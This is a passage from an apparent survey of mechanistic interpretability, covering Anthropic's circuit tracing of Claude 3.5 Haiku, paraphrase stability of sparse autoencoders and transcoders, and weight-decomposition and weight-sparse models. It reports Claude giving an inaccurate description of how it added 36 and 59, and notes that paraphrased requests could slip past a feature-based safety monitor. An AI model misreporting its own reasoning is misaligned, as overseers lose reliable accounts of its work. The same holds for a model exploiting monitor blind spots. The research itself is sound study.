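One could also reply that the competing circuits are different descriptions of the same computation, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, but its own circuits were not interchangeable in function. It also cites Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores from ablations can change considerably with seemingly minor choices of method.

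It is also unclear how far results from toy networks apply to larger ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested language models from three families on ordinary questions, trying every subset of the units a researcher would have reported as the explanation. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident.

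## Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits, read from a stand-in model

Nanda and colleagues could work from the modular-addition network's own weights because it had one layer and one task. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, is far larger and can write verse, add numbers and answer questions in several languages. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published accounts of how it does some of these things, based on a second, more readable model they had trained to imitate part of Claude. This stand-in imitates calculations inside Claude, whereas LIME's linear model imitates only a classifier's outputs.

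### Why single neurons resist description

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a list of activations called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Other layers, made of units like the 512 in the modular-addition network, process each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream.

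*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that we can't take such a model apart by describing one neuron at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer, have the same problem. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

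Suppose a model represents Texas as (1, 0), chemistry as (−0.5, 0.87) and French as (−0.5, −0.87). Someone who looks only at the first number cannot tell chemistry from French, because it is −0.5 for both. The two numbers together distinguish all three concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts by rewriting a short list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its equation is

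SAE(x) = D φ(E x + b) + c ≈ x

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model. The matrix E and the constants b turn x into one total for each feature (a pattern of activations that may stand for something), and φ sets most of these totals to zero. The matrix D and the constants c turn the remaining features back into an approximation of x. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to keep the approximation close and few features active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied an autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It turns 768 activations into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at once.

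In the example with two numbers, the rows of E can be the three pairs, φ can replace negative totals with zero, and b and c can be zero. The activations for Texas then give totals of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Only the Texas feature stays active, and D returns exactly (1, 0). If Texas and chemistry occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both features come out at 0.5, half their correct value. The method therefore works best when few concepts are present at a time.

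A transcoder has the same form but a different target:

TC(x) = D φ(E x + b) + c ≈ MLP(x)

Now x is the input to a layer of units called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and MLP(x) is the output. A transcoder imitates a step in the model's calculation, while an autoencoder describes what the model represents at one point. Transcoders are better for studying circuits because researchers can trace one set of features to the next without passing through the original neurons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders to extend the method described below to models that also process images.

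### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out Anthropic's method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For layer n,

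aₙ = φ(Eₙ xₙ)

ŷₙ = Σ Dₘₙ aₘ, summed over layers m = 1 to n

where aₙ lists the layer's feature activations and ŷₙ is the transcoder's imitation of the layer's true output, yₙ. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷₙ − yₙ‖² + λ Σ tanh(k × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The first sum is the error over all layers. In the second, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖dᵢ‖ is the size of its output weights, and k is a constant. Since tanh rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1, the second sum is roughly a count of active features, and λ is the penalty for each one, much as it was for each rule in CORELS.

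The version for Claude has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Researchers can replace the original units with the transcoder and let the resulting model predict text. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model, the stand-in predicted the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text. Claude's stand-in reproduced layer outputs less accurately than the research model's, with a normalised error of 21.7% against 11.5%.

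Such errors build up from layer to layer, so in the second step the researchers correct them for the one prompt under study. If a layer's true output is 10 and the transcoder gives 8, they add an error term of 2. In the third step, they hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at the values Claude used on this prompt. With these changes, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as Claude for that prompt.

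The corrections produce the exact match, so it is not evidence that the two models work alike. If a small change to the input moved the layer's true output to 14 and the transcoder's to 9, the stand-in would give 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected stand-in to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

The fourth step is to calculate attributions. With attention fixed, one feature affects another in a simple way:

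contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 0.6 to that feature. The contributions to a feature add up to its total before φ is applied, just as the three terms of the diabetes score added up to a patient's score. These contributions are the arrows in a graph whose nodes are tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs.

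Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the fifth step is to prune the graph to the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten, and the share of behaviour explained falls by 20%. A completeness score measures the share of the important inputs that come from features and tokens instead of error terms or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a looser one left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. Sheng and Fu (2026) showed that such choices can matter in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, which studied models that predict steps of formal proofs. Two models appeared to share many attention heads or few, depending on how the researchers settled ties in the ranking.

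Researchers then label each feature by looking at text that activates it, and they group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates in parallel.

The last step is to test the graph on Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a representation of the state helps determine the answer, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

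Other interventions are less informative than they look. With attention fixed, changing one feature is almost certain to have the direct effects the graph predicts, so only the effects further along and in the output really test the graph. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change an answer, and they usually chose the layers where the effect was largest. In a broader check on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When the researchers made the same change in the research model and its stand-in, the results were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over several layers.

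### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what Claude does.

Attention accounts for many of the failures. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why Claude attended to that word. The reason is probably that the word before it was also "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces Claude's answer of "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers had to investigate further to find features that seem to mark the correct option.

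Error terms cause other failures because they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. When the researchers asked Claude for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same dependence on error terms in an earlier study of feature circuits. The parts its researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 matches the whole model, and removing some of the error terms severely disrupted the model.

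A graph can also mislead by leaving out inactive features. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which familiar names suppress. To explain why it invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers need to know why those features were inactive, but by default the graph shows only active ones.

### Two routes to 95

Addition is the clearest example because researchers can check a feature against every relevant input. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues plotted its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which Claude answers without error. They then traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Two of the paths in the graph run as follows:

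| Path | Features of the inputs | Lookup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One number is near 57 | About 36 plus about 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | The numbers end in 6 and 9 | A 6 ending plus a 9 ending | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A third path, of intermediate precision, also contributes, and late in the model a feature for sums ending in 95 combines the evidence.

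The lookup features are necessary because features add up their inputs. Suppose a feature could detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its total would be f, the contribution from the first number, plus g, the contribution from the second. To respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would need f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) both to be positive. Adding these two totals gives the same result as adding f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of the latter must also be positive, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9.

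Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and Claude confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a 9 ending, Claude answered 91. This counts against the explanation that Claude got 98 by adding 9 to itself, since the same reasoning would predict 92 in the second case. The two paths seem largely separate, but the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one fails.

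Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is not limited to sums written with a plus sign. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced it in the citation with the feature for two 9 endings, Claude changed the year to 1998. The feature therefore has a stable meaning across very different texts, as decomposability requires of a part.

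After Claude answered 95, the researchers asked how it had got the answer. Claude wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The graph for this conversation contained the same set of features as before.

Claude's account is partly right, since the lookup feature does combine a 6 with a 9, but it is inaccurate about the carrying. In the schoolbook method, the tens depend on the ones because of the carried 1, whereas the rough path in Claude barely changed when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features. (The answer of 98 fits either method, because 39 + 59 is also 98 by the schoolbook method.) A pruned graph of an imperfect stand-in could have missed a carrying step, but the intervention on Claude itself makes it unlikely that carrying was the main method.

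Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process. Nothing in training required its explanations to match the method it uses to add. The verbal explanations in Lipton's example from Krening and colleagues had the same weakness.

The graph is a better explanation than Claude's, but it may not be the only good one. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and found patterns for size and for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. They interpreted these patterns as a version of the Clock, with a separate rotation for each divisor. The graph's rough and last-digit features look like low- and high-precision versions of that method, but some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not fit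 the Clock's wave patterns.

### A local stand-in with internal variables

Circuit tracing, like LIME, fits a simpler model to an opaque one, penalises complexity and expresses the result for one case as a sum of contributions. Both methods can therefore fail as in the invented recidivism example, by assigning weights that describe the stand-in and not the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares Anthropic's stand-in to a model organism, which biologists study in place of another organism. Biologists can learn a lot about a human disease from a mouse if the relevant mechanism is the same in both, but they have to check that it is.

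Circuit tracing's main advantage is that its variables include steps inside the model. LIME could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered to the answer "Austin", but it has no variable for Texas, which does not appear in the prompt. LIME changes only the input, while Anthropic's researchers can also change a feature inside Claude and check whether the later steps and the answer change as the graph predicts.

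The stand-in may skip steps that the original model takes. When the research model is given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another through several layers. A cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with a few early features. Its graph is easier to read, but less faithful if the research model does work through the chain.

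The graphs are also narrower in scope than researchers in the field usually want. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish methods such as LIME, which explain why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic interpretability, which is meant to explain how it solves a general class of problems. An attribution graph describes the model's internals, but only for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the connections between features for all prompts at once, and most of the connections for addition made sense. Connections in other cases were much harder to interpret, because many strong ones link features that are never active together and so have no effect.

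Comparing graphs from many prompts may not reveal a general circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) made a similar comparison for addition and five other tasks in five open models, using circuits of neurons and circuits of larger components (attention heads and whole layers of units). With one standard method of finding circuits, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit. For the larger components the median was 88.6%, but much the same components recurred in every task. Ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features do not solve the problem. The reuse of the 6-and-9 feature in citations and tables is more encouraging, though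 it concerns only one part of a circuit.

### Paraphrases and worst cases

If a feature stands for part of a sentence's meaning, it should usually stay active when the sentence is reworded. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff tested this on autoencoders and transcoders for five small open-weight models. They reworded sentences by substituting a synonym for one word, substituting synonyms for every content word before a chosen word, or asking a language model to rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after the rewording.

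Their measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of 20 share ten features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The averages over all layers were:

| Model and stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
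| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.79 means about 18 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 means four or five did. In the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the overlap fell to 0.27 with one synonym and to 0.05 with a full rephrasing. Neither type of stand-in was consistently more stable.

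These figures are lower than ordinary rewording would produce. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for a set of paraphrases and drew a box around them, bounded by the lowest and highest value of each activation. They then searched the box for the point that changed the features most. If two paraphrases had activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box would also contain (1, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. They also chose words with many meanings, whose features are probably less stable than most.

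Their main example is the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at "culture" concerned biology, including one for mould growth. The researchers built a box from small changes, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a point in it where all four features dropped out of the top eight. They warn that a safety monitor relying on these features might let the request through. Such a failure is possible inside the box, but they did not find a sentence that causes it.

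A search can find a bad case but cannot prove that there is no worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used formal verification, which calculates limits that hold for every point in the box. They call an autoencoder or transcoder δ-equivalent to the model if, for every x in the box,

‖x − SAE(x)‖∞ ≤ δ or ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖∞ ≤ δ

respectively, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any one activation. The search gives a lower limit on the smallest possible δ, and the proof gives an upper limit. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1, they proved a typical δ below 1, which is about as large as the changes that altered inputs caused in the model's own activations. Both limits rose in later layers, so the growing error isn't merely a weakness of the proof method.

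The same calculation gives the lowest and highest total each feature can have in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest total.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 to keep its error small throughout each box. This cut the proven limit on the error by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made the autoencoder somewhat less accurate on unaltered sentences. Only two or three of the top 20 features were provably safe. That figure is hard to interpret because, with 14 features active on average, a list of 20 must often include some inactive ones.

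They attribute the remaining instability to the language model. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in for an unstable model ought to be unstable too. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a stand-in is unfaithful. The limits on δ are better evidence, because they compare the stand-in with the model at the same point.

Another weakness of the overlap measure is that it counts a feature as lost if it slips from 20th place to 21st. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), from the same month, examines autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features and set the rest to zero. When someone rewords a sentence about ad blockers, one feature slips from 128th place to 134th and is set to zero, although its strength relative to the others has hardly changed. Other features fall much further, one from 128th to 223rd. The paper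 also proposes a fix.

Ladner and Althoff say that, to their knowledge, their guarantees are the first for mechanistic interpretability of large language models. Three months earlier, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) had proposed a framework for certifying autoencoders. The framework feeds the autoencoder's reconstruction into the rest of the model and examines the resulting predictions, so it covers how errors affect the output as well as how large they are.

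None of this work tests Claude's stand-in model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that anyone can use on models with public weights, but outsiders cannot run it on Claude because its weights are private. Ladner and Althoff leave cross-layer transcoders to future work. Their results are still a reason to trace several wordings of a prompt before drawing conclusions about Claude, especially since the error terms that make a graph match Claude exactly apply to only one wording.

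### How much of Claude becomes transparent

Circuit tracing does not make Claude simulatable in Lipton's sense. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. If each arrow needs a multiplication and an addition, a person working at five seconds per operation would take more than two days to get through 20,000 arrows. The answer would be approximate because of the pruning. The simplified diagram for 36 + 59 is easy to follow, but it doesn't include the numbers needed to calculate an output.

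The method doesn't provide algorithmic transparency either. It describes Claude only after training, whereas Nanda and colleagues used copies saved during training to follow a circuit as it formed. Training a stand-in also adds uncertainty, because Paulo and Belrose, cited by Ladner and Althoff, found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features.

The method does supply some decomposability. One feature has a plain meaning, adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and interventions confirm that it affects Claude's answers. Most features are harder to describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so a label such as "say 'during'" is too broad for any one feature. Even with the arithmetic feature, they first thought it detected sums ending in 5, and saw the mistake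 only when they plotted it on all 10,000 problems. A feature that seems to represent harmful requests can't be checked on every relevant input in this way.

A sensible label is also weak evidence by itself. According to Ladner and Althoff, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights score about as well on automated interpretability tests as those trained on trained models. Random networks have learned nothing, so a readable feature need not reflect anything the model learned. The claim that circuit tracing shows how Claude works therefore needs support from interventions on the original model. Where those interventions succeed, they make parts of Claude's calculation decomposable for particular prompts, but how its attention patterns are computed and what the error terms contain remain opaque.

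## Small language models explained weight by weight

Lipton's definition of decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for every parameter of a model. Circuit tracing doesn't attempt this for Claude, because the features in its graphs belong to a stand-in model with its own weights. Researchers have come closer with much smaller language models. One group split the weights of a trained model into simpler parts and interpreted some of those parts. Another trained models in which nearly every weight is zero, leaving far fewer to explain.

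### Splitting a finished model's weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, to decompose a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. They had trained the model on a large public collection of text. The lead researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of parts:

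W ≈ Σ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It adds one pattern, uᵢ, to the output in proportion to how strongly the incoming activations match another pattern, vᵢ.

A matrix can be split into parts in many ways. Suppose a matrix turns the activations (x, y) into (2x + y, y). If we split it by input, one part reads x and adds (2x, 0), and the other reads y and adds (y, y). If we split it by output, one part reads 2x + y and adds it in the first position, and the other reads y and adds it in the second. Both splits add up exactly to the original matrix. But if x and y are never active together, the split by input needs only one part at a time, while the split by output needs both whenever y is active.

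VPD chooses among such splits by training the parts to have four properties:

- They add up to the model's weights (parameter faithfulness). A remainder term makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.
- As few of them as possible are necessary for any one input (minimality).
- The necessary parts reproduce the model's output whichever of the other parts are present (mechanistic faithfulness).
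- Each part does as little as possible (simplicity). Besides having rank one, a part incurs a penalty that grows with how often it is necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 have any effect. On average, 205 of those, or about 2%, are necessary for a given token. The decomposition covers only 28 million of the 67 million weights, because they left out the embedding, which converts tokens into activations and back.

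A second neural network estimates how necessary each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Based on the dimensions the researchers give, it has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This second network is also opaque, so the decomposition would be hard to trust without a separate check on the network's estimates.

### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

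The check is a form of ablation. The usual way to test a circuit is to remove everything outside it at once and see whether the output stays the same, but this can mislead when two removed parts cancel each other out. If one part raises the score for a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing. Both then look unnecessary, although removing either one alone would change the score.

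VPD therefore also tests partial removals. It multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the estimated importance of the part and r is a number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength at all. Some values of r are random. Others come from a search for the combination that changes the model's output most, which is the adversarial element in the method's name.

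This requirement also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. In a lookup table, each part reproduces the model's output for one training text and is useless for any other. It would pass the usual test, since all the irrelevant parts would be off, but it fails when some of them are partly on and interfere with the output.

The finished decomposition passes this test only when the search is short. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean the altered model gave that token a probability of 44%.

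| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With 80 steps, the equivalent probability is about 2%, and with 160 it is practically zero, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think greater robustness is achievable but don't want it to be complete, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts that play no real role. They haven't settled on how much robustness is enough.

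Keeping only the necessary parts also makes the model worse at predicting text. Its loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02, depending on what happens to the other parts. The original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training and 2.84 after 27%, so the selected parts miss much of what it learned later.

### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction through two main paths. On one path, parts in the first layer respond to "princess", and parts in the last attention layer carry the information that she is female to "lost". Removing one of these attention parts changed the model's top prediction to "his". Parts on the other path respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that could follow it.

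When the researchers pruned the model in the usual way, by switching off everything outside the circuit, only six parts remained. These six gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, which is suspicious because the whole model gave it a lower one. Under adversarial ablation, the circuit's probability for "her" fell below 0.05%. Pruning with the adversarial test left 150 parts, and the lowest probability the search found for that circuit was 44.3%.

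The six parts are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the computations that favour other words. An account based on them alone would be short and plausible, but it would understate how much of the model is involved. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault. They do not try to explain all 150 parts.

For "The prince lost", adversarial pruning left 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 at the same positions in the sentence. The parts that carry femaleness were missing, as expected. The usual pruning again left six parts. With only these six, the model predicted "his" for the princess sentence, which suggests that it defaults to a male pronoun.

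The arrows in these graphs are attributions, which Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish from the computation itself:

attribution of s to t = slope of t with respect to s × activation of s × importance of s

Suppose t is zero until s exceeds 3 and then equals s − 3. If s is 5, the slope is 1 and the attribution is 5 (taking the importance as 1). But t is only 2, and it would be zero if s fell to 3. The attribution describes how sensitive t is at this point but omits the rule connecting s to t. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone, so explaining the graph is not the same as explaining the computation. A full explanation would include the rule at every step, and the researchers have made only a preliminary study of those rules.

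### Comparison with transcoders, and an edit by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders, the components of Claude's stand-in, on the same model. They replaced all four of the model's MLP layers at once and compared the increase in loss for a given number of active parts or features. VPD did better under three ways of counting these. But it had an advantage because it is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to imitate each layer. When all the methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD's overall lead disappeared, although it still adapted better to objectives it had not been trained on.

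To compare how readable VPD's parts and ordinary transcoder features were, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activated a part or feature and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The parts scored about as well as the features when the researchers ignored parts with very low importance.

VPD has a clearer advantage in two other respects. One is that its results depend less on how many parts the researcher allows. Larger transcoders tend to break a general feature into many narrow ones, but when Bushnaq and colleagues raised VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count they used for this test.

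VPD also works on attention layers, which transcoders leave out. How much a token attends to an earlier one depends on how well its query matches the earlier token's key, and separate weight matrices produce the queries and keys. In the second layer, one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention across several attention heads. Circuit tracing often cannot explain why Claude attends to a particular word, so this is progress, though in a far simpler model.

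Someone who understands a weight should be able to change the model deliberately. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face, and rarely to the same character elsewhere. They kept one part's input pattern and replaced its output pattern with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

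The researchers compared the hand edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the weights. A LoRA trained on 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. One trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in text generally, so editing by hand could be useful when labelled examples are scarce. The researchers admit they cherry-picked this case because the model had so few parts devoted to emoticons.

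A reader commenting on *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, pointed out that VPD favours parts that matter for few tokens, but the circuits people most want to understand, such as those behind deception, may be active on many. VPD can represent parts that are nearly always necessary, as the two attention parts are, but it is not known whether it would separate a complicated, constantly active process into readable pieces.

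The resources VPD requires are another obstacle to using it on larger models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, propose a less demanding method that approximates each matrix as the product of two matrices of mostly zeros. Each resulting part has rank one and few connections. The method reached the same accuracy as transcoders and VPD with less than 1% of the data they used, and the researchers applied it to a matrix from a model with 27 billion weights. Their main comparisons count connections, which shows that the circuits are small but not how well people can interpret them.

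### Training with nearly every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took the opposite approach and changed how the model learns. They trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, positive or negative, and set the others to zero. For example, if they could keep only two of the weights 0.9, 0.05, −0.7 and 0.4, they would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough.

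Training starts with all the weights and usually reduces the number of nonzero ones over the first half. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others, which discourages the superposition that makes ordinary neurons hard to describe.

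One matrix keeps all its weights. It adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token, so every entry has an obvious meaning. Without it, the sparse weights would have to encode which tokens commonly follow one another.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In others, it must decide whether to close one bracket or two, whether a variable holds text or a set, or whether to read or write a file based on its name.

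For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that achieves a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. It learns an on-off switch for every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. When a node is off, its activation is fixed at its average. Each switch has the same setting for all prompts and tokens, so the circuit describes a whole task, whereas Anthropic's attribution graphs each describe one prompt.

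On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit from the sparse model while leaving the rest intact badly damaged the model's performance on the task. By this test, the circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary, though the test always sets switched-off nodes to their average activation, which is a milder condition than VPD's search.

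### Nine weights that close a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds and so detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as the key and the type as the value, which is the information that attention copies. The query is practically constant, so the last token attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type.
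3. A positive result promotes a closing double mark, and a negative result promotes a single one.

Suppose the string has an opening double quote followed by four other tokens. The match between query and key is 5 for the quote and 0 for the other tokens. The quote's value, which records its type, is +1, and the other tokens' values are 0. Attention gives each token a share proportional to e raised to its match, so the quote gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 97%. The head therefore outputs +0.97, and the model closes the string with a double quote. If the opening quote were single, the head would output −0.97.

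Every weight in this circuit has an explanation, and a person can do the calculation by hand. The circuit meets Lipton's standards for decomposability and, on its own, for simulatability. But it uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and attention channels to the rest of the network. The other 32 may serve purposes that don't show up in this task. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the nodes have the same meaning across the full range of training data.

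The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit that tracks a variable's type is only partly readable. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code first assigns a value, then uses the name to find that place again.

### A mistake predicted from the circuit

The circuit for closing lists is stronger evidence that such explanations are right. Each opening bracket activates a detector. One attention head averages the detector's value over all tokens so far, and another predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

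An average is a poor way to count, because the same count gives a lower average in a longer text. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the threshold separates the two cases. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.05, so the model will close one bracket when it should close two.

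Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full, unpruned model, which made the expected mistake on long nested lists. Its errors closely followed the weakening of the activation that represents depth. The researchers also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment would raise the average. When they put such a comment before a simple list, the model closed two brackets instead of one.

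Someone who knew only the task would have expected correct answers in both cases, so these predictions required some knowledge of the mechanism, unlike predictions of the modular-addition network's answers. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake. They may compute depth by averaging too, but the shared mistake doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

This circuit is less self-contained than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out for simplicity have another 1,217. They also removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

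### Doubts about pruned circuits

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked readable. But Drori also found several signs that pruning could produce circuits the original model did not use.

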